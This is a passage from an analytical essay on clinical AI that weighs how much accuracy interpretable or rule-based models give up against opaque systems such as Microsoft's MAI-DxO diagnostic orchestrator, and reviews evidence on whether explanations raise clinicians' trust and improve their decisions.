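| Readable model | Smallest loss | Median loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.015 | 0.149 | 0.616 |
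| Decision tree | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| XNNTab | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.064 |

Both sides of the dispute could cite this table, since logistic regression fails badly on three of the datasets while XNNTab nearly keeps up on all but one. But XNNTab is readable in a weaker sense than a short rule list. Its sparse autoencoder breaks up the activity inside a neural network into simpler features, and people then need an accurate description of each feature. If a description is wrong, the doctor again has an explanation that doesn't match the model.

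Requiring explicit rules can considerably reduce accuracy on clinical data. With 3,000 training patients, the rules in *Medical Heuristic Learning* scored 13 percentage points below the best conventional model at predicting depression, so the abstract overstates the method's performance in calling it comparable to the state of the art.

### Foundation models for tables

Small samples have favored simple models because flexible ones would overfit, but tabular foundation models may change this. Developers train a large neural network once on many tables. A hospital then gives it a small table of patients with known diagnoses and a new patient's findings, and the network predicts her diagnosis without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a prominent example. If such models work as well on clinical tables,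 choosing a readable model will sacrifice more accuracy in rare diseases and small hospitals, where rules have looked most useful.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses a local linear formula for each case to make this kind of prediction readable. A doctor could read the formula for patient C much as she reads the diabetes formula. But patient A would get different weights, so an auditor couldn't check the whole model by reading one formula.

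*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores interpretability as a separate criterion in healthcare. Part of the score depends on whether a prediction was driven by findings clinicians would expect, such as hemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. The pneumonia models could score well on this and still be dangerous, because asthma affected their predictions, as clinicians would expect, but lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.

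### Images, signals and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where rules can't use the raw data directly. This problem didn't arise with the pneumonia data because seven of the 46 findings, such as a collapsed lung, came from chest X-rays that somebody had already read. The additive model's AUROC therefore depends partly on how well people read the X-rays.

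For a fair comparison, developers would train a readable and an opaque network on the same images and compare their AUROC at a hospital that supplied no training data. A concept bottleneck model would probably be somewhat less accurate than the opaque network, because it misidentifies some findings and can't use anything outside its list of findings.

Rudin holds that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. This is most plausible when the model can still use the whole image and only has to organize its evidence in a way people can follow. A heat map of the image regions a network used does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged, but it explains very little. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

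An opaque image model can also be less accurate than its test results suggest. Rudin cites a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines. Hospitals tend to use these machines for patients who are too sick to move, so the word helps predict disease in one hospital's data but may not help elsewhere. A readable model would lose this advantage, but hospitals shouldn't want a model that relies on it.

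The loss of accuracy on signals probably falls in between. A heart tracing yields standard measurements, such as the heart rate and the time between waves, which an additive model can use as it uses blood pressure. The loss should be small for diseases that show up in these measurements, and larger for those that show up only in subtle features of the tracing's shape.

For text, the effect of rules on accuracy depends on which part of the task they handle. Rules alone are less accurate than radiologists at interpreting reports, but they can be better than a language model at applying written criteria. Calculating O-RADS scores with the fixed formula raised GPT-4's accuracy, because the formula defines the correct score. The gain might be smaller for a current model.

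### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The newest opaque systems don't need a table. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians at diagnosing over 300 unusual cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

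In the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper, which is a language model with the full case file, reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test someone orders, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, since "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

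Another language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the grader on five, mostly because they found it too strict.

The orchestrator has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Another objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The orchestrator, using the same model, asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the correct diagnosis with a blood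 test, for a total of $795.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels together | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the models worked on all 304. Most of the accuracy came from o3. Adding one panel raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not significant, but cut the cost of testing by 40%.

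The physicians in the preprint could not use search engines or other references, which made the comparison unfair to them. The *Science* version includes physicians who could. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians with references got 36% of the hard cases right, compared with 22% for those without and 83% for the orchestrator. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the orchestrator got 80% right and physicians 47%.

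The test conditions cannot explain so large a gap, but the test compares the system with individual generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. The 304 hard cases also include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

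Opaque language models have also done well in other studies, at least on the final diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of actual emergency patients in Boston. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarizes a study in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing plausible alternatives. This weakness affects explanation as well as accuracy, because doctors check a diagnosis partly by asking what else it could be.

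### What a rule requirement would give up

Nori and colleagues did not test a rule-based system on their cases, so any figure for the accuracy lost by requiring rules is a guess. The loss depends largely on what the rules have to do. Suppose the orchestrator gets 83 of 100 hard cases right, while a rule base covers 40 of the cases and gets 36 of them right. Written criteria would confirm 50 of the orchestrator's correct diagnoses and 5 of its wrong ones.

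| Requirement | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Rules must make every diagnosis | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Rules must confirm every diagnosis | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| The software labels diagnoses as confirmed or unconfirmed | 83 | 17 | 0 |

In this example, using rules alone for every diagnosis would lose more than half of the correct answers, and the real loss might be larger. The cases range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumor. Nori and colleagues point out that expert-level systems for step-by-step diagnosis have existed for decades in fields such as kidney disease and trauma, but that the need to collect detailed knowledge from experts kept them from spreading. A language model could now draft many of the rules, though experts would still have to check them.

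Labeling diagnoses as confirmed or unconfirmed doesn't reduce accuracy, and it shows the doctor which ones need more of her time. In the example, 91% of the confirmed diagnoses are right (50 of 55), compared with 73% of the unconfirmed ones (33 of 45). This approach suits the hand sanitizer case. The opaque model did the hard part, which was thinking of hand sanitizer. Checking the idea was easy because a blood test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, and a doctor can compare that result with a written criterion without knowing where the idea came from.

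The orchestrator's own ranked list and debate are readable too, but they have the same weakness as other written reasoning from language models.

### Why published hybrids often show no cost

Many studies of hybrids are too small to detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose a black box and a hybrid give different diagnoses for 10% of patients, and the black box is right in six out of ten of these cases. The hybrid is then two percentage points less accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,900 test patients. The Pima dataset covers 768 women, and some studies test on only 154 of them. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a study is compatible with a loss a hospital would care about, so researchers should report the largest loss their data can't rule out.

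The accuracy cost also depends on the dataset. The Pima data has eight findings, all named and medically meaningful, and Rudin would expect a black box to have no advantage on such data. The two diabetes rules alone are about as accurate as a small neural network, so combining them with the network can't lose much accuracy. A result like this doesn't carry over to a hospital record with thousands of findings.

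Weak baselines have a similar effect. Rudin complained that researchers make interpretable models look bad by testing old ones, but developers of hybrids can also make theirs look good by comparing them with weak models. Wielinga and Heyninck's largest gain on patient data, for example, came from correcting a model that had learned essentially nothing. A developer who wants to show that adding rules doesn't reduce accuracy should compare the hybrid with a well-tuned boosted-tree model and, on small samples, a tabular foundation model.

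Many hybrids also find more sick patients only by raising more false alarms, and lowering an ordinary network's cutoff has the same effect. The network with the rule-weighted loss, for example, had a sensitivity of 72% and a precision of 63%. To see whether the rules help, researchers should lower the plain network's cutoff until it also finds 72% of the diabetic women, and then compare precision. If the plain network's precision is then 66%, the rules lowered precision by three percentage points, even though the original comparison seemed to favor them.

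Overall accuracy can hide the opposite problem, missed diagnoses, as it does in the coverage and accuracy curve.

Few of the studies test their systems at another hospital. Kang and colleagues warn that even small changes in data format can cause errors. It isn't obvious which part of a hybrid would lose more accuracy. A guideline rule doesn't depend on where the training data came from, but a rule learned from data may hold only at some hospitals. The asthma rule, for example, would fail wherever patients with asthma and pneumonia don't go straight to intensive care, and testing on patients from the same hospitals can't reveal this.

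### When the cost is near zero, moderate or large

Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative was to make anyone who introduces a black box report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. This would be easier to enforce, and it would let a hospital compare each product with interpretable models. Until such figures exist, the type of data and the kind of readability required give a rough idea of how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose.

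Explainable models lose almost no accuracy if the findings are already in a table, their effects mostly add up, and doctors accept curves and a few pairwise interaction terms as readable. Caruana and colleagues' additive models came within 0.001 of the best black box's AUROC or beat it. Explainable models can even be more accurate than black boxes if written criteria define the diagnosis, as with O-RADS scores, or if there are only a few dozen training patients and the rules add knowledge that the data lacks.

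A moderate loss of accuracy, from a few percentage points to somewhat more than ten, is likely when there are thousands of patients and many interacting findings, and the developers limit the model to straight-line relationships or a short list of rules. Logistic regression on readmission and the written rules for depression are examples. Developers can often reduce this loss by using a more flexible readable model, but the doctor then has 56 graphs to look at instead of five rules.

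Explainability probably reduces accuracy a lot if the rules have to work directly on pixels or raw signals, or cover an open-ended range of diseases, as in the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. The loss is much smaller if the rules only have to check a diagnosis that an opaque model has proposed and the patient's tests can confirm.

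## Whether explanations raise clinicians' trust

Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy because they expect clinicians to distrust a system without explanations. Whether explanations raise trust depends partly on how researchers define trust.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually assess clinicians' trust by asking them about it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a typical set of questions. Clinicians who had tried the tool rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I can trust the system". Interviewers then asked whether particular moments had made them start to trust the predictions or feel skeptical. Other researchers show clinicians several explanations of the same prediction and ask which they prefer.

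Some survey questions about trust are almost leading. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists wording from earlier studies, including "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Respondents who agree with that statement are endorsing the developers' hypothesis, but their agreement doesn't measure a change in trust.

Even with better wording, these methods can't show that the trust is deserved, because they don't compare it with how often the system is right. Suppose a diabetes model is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors say for each patient whether they trust the prediction, first without an explanation and then with two kinds of explanation.

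| | Right predictions trusted (of 80) | Wrong predictions trusted (of 20) | All predictions trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 8 | 84 |

Doctors who see the persuasive explanation trust 90% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart. With the informative explanation, they trust 95% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. A survey of average trust would still favor the persuasive explanation.

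Clinicians can report trust in a system that makes no predictions. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 16 HIV care staff at one US health system about a static mock-up, including their trust in it. The researchers told the staff that the risk levels it showed were only illustrations. The staff's answers could help improve the design, but they could not reflect the system's accuracy.

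Stated trust is also a weak guide to how much clinicians rely on a tool. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance on a tool for classifying skin lesions. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported higher stated trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, but only 11 documented a favorable change in what clinicians did.

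### What the reviews found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of AI results on medical images. Of these, 33 measured trust or confidence directly. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), searched up to March 2023 and found only ten suitable studies, on images and on tables of patient data.

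| Review | Studies of trust | Higher | Mixed | No effect | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The imaging review is weaker support for explanations than it appears because most of its studies are small. The median study had ten clinicians, and the largest, with 118 participants, used non-experts. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. In 20 studies, the researchers collected ratings without any comparison, so some of the 24 positive results may show that trust was high without showing that explanations raised it. Only one of the 51 studies counted as rule-based, while 37 used attribution methods such as heat maps, so the review is weak evidence about rules.

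Where results were mixed, the effect on trust often depended on the kind of explanation or the clinicians' expertise. In the one study where trust fell, radiologists saw attribution maps that located prostate lesions poorly, so they were probably right to trust the system less.

The positive results in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review need similar care. In one of the five studies, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust AI results they found easier to understand, but doctors who already trust a tool may judge it easier to understand. Another study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust. The review's largest experiment, with 223 physicians reading chest X-rays, found that marking the relevant area on the image had little or no effect on trust. One of the three "no effect" results came from only two physicians, whose ratings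 the researchers used to develop a way of scoring trust.

The two mixed results came from the same team, which studied doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations they found long or redundant, and others searched them for support for decisions they had already made. An explanation cannot correct trust in either case.

Using a system may raise trust more than explanations do. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compared four versions of a breast cancer tool with different amounts of explanation. Trust in the other versions differed from trust in the simplest by at most 0.15 points on the rating scale, and none of the differences was significant. But trust was higher after using any version than before the experiment, by up to 0.94 points. Ud Din and colleagues report that the study had 28 clinicians and rate it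 as one of eight with a low risk of bias.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another scoping review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. Experienced clinicians also trusted AI less than junior ones, who stand to gain more from its help. Both patterns are reassuring on average, but individual clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one.

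### When explanations count for more than accuracy

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 hypothetical clinical AI systems whose descriptions varied in eight ways. Interface familiarity had the largest reported effect on trust (0.71), followed by team consensus (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

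If each figure is the gain from replacing the less favorable version of a feature with the more favorable one, and if the gains can be added together, a less accurate system with a good explanation would score 0.53 higher than a more accurate one without it. A company could then gain more trust by adding a chart than by reducing the system's errors, even if the chart didn't describe the model faithfully. Hospitals should therefore compare error rates before they ask clinicians which product they trust.

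Hybrids that apply rules first carry a particular risk. A doctor who trusts the whole system more because it gave an exact reason for patient A's diagnosis may also be more willing to accept patient C's result, which comes from the black box. The software can reduce this risk by showing clearly which part produced each answer.

Doctors may have had good reason to give accuracy little weight. A doctor knows that a company's accuracy figure may not hold at her hospital, but she can judge an explanation for herself. The size of the effect also depends on how much accuracy varied between the descriptions, since an increase from 90% to 95% should move trust less than one from 60% to 95%. Ríos-Díaz attributes 80% of the total effect to the five features that concern process, such as explainability, and 20% to the three that concern outcomes. If all eight features had equal effects, the process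 features would still have accounted for 63%.

When asked directly, clinicians give accuracy more weight than explanations. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez collected 41 questionnaires and interviewed six health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as reasons to trust a system but still wanted explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The margins of error imply only about 60 respondents. People may believe that evidence of accuracy matters most and still respond more to an explanation when they rate a particular system.

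In a smaller experiment, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 participants each judged one of three imagined systems. One system received clearly lower ratings for explainability than the other two (3.9 against about 4.5), but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

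If an explanation leads clinicians to trust a system more than they should, experience may not correct this quickly. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. algorithms*, showed physicians an AI classification of patients into two types, along with evidence that both types responded equally to a medicine. The physicians generally continued to trust the classification. In a second experiment, physicians failed to notice that the medicine did not work for anyone.

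### Explanations in the form of rules

Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, tested a hybrid that estimates health risk in pregnancy. Twelve fuzzy rules from obstetric guidelines first turn findings such as blood pressure and blood sugar into a score from 0 to 100. An XGBoost model then predicts the risk level from that score and seven other inputs. On a dataset of 1,014 records, the hybrid reached an accuracy of 88.7% and an AUROC of 0.97.

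Fourteen clinicians in Bangladesh reviewed three cases in an online survey. For each case, they chose among three displays: the risk score alone, SHAP (which splits a prediction among the patient's findings), and SHAP with the fuzzy rules.

| Preferred display | Low-risk case | Medium-risk case | High-risk case | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with SHAP | 11 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| SHAP alone | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
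| Score only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Yesmin and colleagues report that clinicians preferred the hybrid display in 30 of 42 choices (71.4%). The same 14 people made all 42 choices, which is weaker evidence than 42 separate opinions. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, and ten worked in teaching hospitals. The researchers acknowledge that senior doctors may want something different.

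The display with the rules also included the patient's clinical measurements, so clinicians may have preferred it for the extra information. They preferred it by the smallest margin in the high-risk case, where a mistake would matter most. Preferring a display also doesn't mean trusting it. In 23 of the 42 responses (54.8%), clinicians said they would trust the explanation in practice, in 13 they might, and in 6 they would not. They rated clarity at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

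The rules also explain less of the prediction than they seem to. They account exactly for the fuzzy score, but XGBoost makes the prediction, and the score was only its third most important input. The most important was a measure of access to healthcare. The original records lacked this measure, so Yesmin and colleagues added synthetic values for Bangladesh's eight regions. A clinician could therefore find the explanation clear and sensible, and trust a prediction that depends heavily on synthetic data.

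Other comparisons do not show a general preference for rules. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, clinicians preferred SHAP to explanations drawn from decision trees in 58% of cases. The specialists who judged explanations for ventricular tachycardia also rated SHAP and decision trees above written rules.

The 118 non-experts in the imaging review saw either counterfactual explanations, which show a change that would reverse the prediction, or one of two attribution methods. The counterfactual group reported significantly more trust. Like a rule, a counterfactual explanation can show a doctor the cutoff. For patient A, the explanation would be that the diabetes rule would no longer apply at a BMI of 29.9.

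### Explanations that fit clinicians' own reasoning

Interviews can show in more detail why clinicians trust a system, but they cover fewer people. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about a tool that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians valued explanations that were clear and plausible and helped them act, especially in complex or unfamiliar cases. Explanations helped establish trust at first but mattered less as clinicians became familiar with the tool. Two participants thought less experienced staff needed explanations more.

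Most of the 14 clinicians already used decision-support tools without AI, and crude rule-based scores were still common in their units. Many found the existing systems too simple. Readable rules were therefore not new to them, and they wanted a tool that could also adapt to the individual patient.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. This did not worry them much, provided the alert was accurate. But the researchers had deliberately chosen alerts that turned out to be correct. At the bedside, a nurse does not yet know whether the patient will deteriorate, and conflicting reasons may be one of her few warnings that the alert is wrong.

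Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a screening tool. The tool uses a patient's questionnaires to estimate how likely each of four treatments is to be the right one, such as treatment for depression or for panic disorder. The psychologists trusted it more because it showed its uncertainty, listed the findings for and against each prediction, and presented scores that resembled questionnaire totals. Questionnaire totals follow a simple rule that psychologists can apply by hand and that gives the same result every time. An emergency physician in the acute-care study similarly said that a black box "needs to at least make logical sense".

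Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that matches the user's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of good performance. A doctor who knows the guideline behind the diabetes rule can trust the rule intrinsically, but she would need results from past patients to trust it extrinsically. The psychologists asked for continuing evaluation data, which could support extrinsic trust, and were willing to rely on the tool only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before the clinical interview.

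Checking whether a model's explanation matches clinical reasoning is a sensible first check. Any doctor who saw that a pneumonia model treated asthma as a protective factor would object. But the check fails if the doctor and the model share a mistake, for example because both follow an outdated guideline. It can also lead a doctor to reject a correct prediction because it relies on a pattern she has never learned.

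Some clinicians want less technical detail than developers offer. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use and act on a result, while the experts stressed technical characteristics and performance. The interviewees largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, so a hospital's approval may partly replace an explanation.

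These interview groups are small and not random samples. Rahman and colleagues recruited through their own collaborators and people those collaborators suggested, and Kelly and colleagues spoke to staff involved in piloting the tool. Clinicians who volunteer for such projects may be more open to AI than their colleagues.

### Visible reasoning and tool use

Language models can now show the sources they looked up as well as their reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge answers to 315 exam and textbook cases that included images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and a clinical calculator, from o3 without tools, and from the older GPT-4o, which gave no reasoning.

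In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found that adenosine can severely narrow the airways, and recommended verapamil instead, which was the reference answer. A doctor could check this recommendation against the guideline o3 cited, which is a better basis for trust than written reasoning alone.

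The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84.1%), most often because it cited literature or guidelines (119). They rejected it in the other 50 cases, most often because it went in circles (21) or misapplied what it had found (15).

They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues call this behavioral trust, but it is a stated intention, since nobody treated a patient. The rankings for o3 with tools compare with accuracy as follows.

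| Answer by o3 with tools | Ranked first | Ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| Right (110) | 105 | 5 |
| Wrong (205) | 49 | 156 |

The model was right in only 34.9% of the cases, although it could name up to five answers for each. The physicians sorted its answers fairly well, but 49 of the 154 they ranked first (32%) were wrong. Yan and colleagues count these 49 as over-reliance, which is too harsh because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong. Adding a fourth option, "none of these", would have tested trust better.

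The 315 cases make the preference fairly certain for these three physicians, but they are weak evidence of other doctors' preferences. The comparison was also only nominally blind, since the physicians could easily recognize the version that searched for guidelines. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably answer more of the cases correctly. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because newer models, including GPT-5, hide the individual tool steps from users. Doctors using those models may therefore not see the steps that these physicians valued.

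## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation that raises clinicians' trust improves their decisions only if they accept right advice or reject wrong advice more often, and the gain in one is larger than any loss in the other.

### Counting right and wrong advice

Suppose a doctor examines 100 patients and records whether she thinks each one has diabetes. She then sees a system's answer for each patient and may change her own. Her initial answers are right for 70 patients, and the system's are right for 80. They agree on 70 patients and are both right about 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, and because there are only two possible answers, either she or the system is right about each.

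| | Doctor switches to the system's answer | Doctor keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| System right, doctor wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| System wrong, doctor right (10 patients) | 4 (over-reliance) | 6 |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the same four outcomes but leaves out cases where the advice matched the doctor's own opinion, because nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Here the doctor ends up right about 78 patients (60 + 12 + 6).

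Suppose the software now adds a persuasive or an informative explanation, like those in the earlier example about trust.

| | Right advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 6 | 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 16 | 8 | 84 |
| Doctor always follows the system | 20 | 0 | 80 |

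Even the persuasive explanation raises accuracy, because the system is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. If the system were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, the same change in the doctor's behavior would lower accuracy by two points. An experiment that reports only average accuracy therefore can't show which kind of explanation it tested.

The last row is a useful benchmark because a doctor who scores below it would have done better by always following the system. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes this comparison. Physicians reviewed four cases, three of them with AI advice. The researchers simulated the results of always following the advice, and analyzed good and poor advice separately.

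### Heat maps and chest X-rays

The best-known experiment with wrong AI advice is a randomized study of 457 clinicians that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. As McKnight's Senior Living reported, the clinicians read short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One bias was to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also got a heat map of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

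Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives their accuracy with it.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps recovered only about two of them. That recovery could be due to chance, since the true effect could lie anywhere from about three points worse to seven points better. The heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray with little bearing on the disease, but clinicians had to notice this and work out what it meant. A rule list would have shown them "if age is at least 80, then pneumonia", which most doctors would reject as quickly as the asthma rule, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test explanations of that kind.

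Susanne Gaube and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. This was the experiment with 223 physicians that found little effect of annotations on trust. The researchers gave advice with or without a mark on the X-ray and labeled it as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest with annotated advice labeled as AI, and physicians who weren't radiologists gained much more than radiologists. But all the advice was correct, so anyone who agreed with it scored better, and the experiment could measure under-reliance but not over-reliance.

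In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave physicians advice that was sometimes wrong. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with suggestions from a simulated assistant. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. Some got a local explanation, which marked the suspicious area on the image, and others got a global one, which showed typical examples of the disease from other patients.

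| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the area helped more than the other explanation when the advice was right, but made little difference when the advice was wrong. Physicians who got wrong advice misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the cases with either explanation. Nobody received advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either explanation is better than none.

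AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a newer way of testing the effect of wrong advice. Researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI system's mammography recommendations by one category, so that the errors were plausible. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The report's main conclusion is that AI can mislead radiologists and make the error more persuasive. However, six readers are very few, and because the heat maps always came last, practice or boredom may have affected the results.

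### Rules and decision trees as explanations

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment where a system advised on insulin doses for managing diabetes. One group of participants saw the rule behind each piece of advice, another saw a similar past situation, and a third saw only the advice. The rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. Neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

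The participants were members of the public, not clinicians. A layperson who reads "if the patient plans to exercise, then lower the dose" can see which factor mattered but lacks the medical knowledge to challenge the advice. A diabetes nurse might do better. The result is still a reason for caution about hybrid systems, because it shows that people can understand a rule and make a mistake by following it.

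Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung lesions with a conversational AI that explained its suggestions through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The AI gave wrong suggestions more often in one half of the 40 cases than in the other. The doctors could study the patient's records for up to 90 seconds before they saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose among three diagnoses.

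The format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Decision trees required the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest to use. Highlighted text got the highest ratings for trust, although the researchers had predicted it would get the lowest.

The experiment had little chance of finding an effect on accuracy, because the doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They made about 31 errors in 880 diagnoses, spread over four formats. The cases were easy enough that the doctors rarely needed the AI or its explanations. A fair test of explanations needs cases that clinicians often get wrong by themselves.

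### Annotated brain scans

The strongest recent result in favor of explanations comes from a crossover trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Each read every scan on three separate occasions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

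When the advice was right, annotated predictions raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. For example, a reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time. The 1.84 estimate combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation. It also excludes scans with wrong advice, so it doesn't measure whether annotations made mistakes more convincing.

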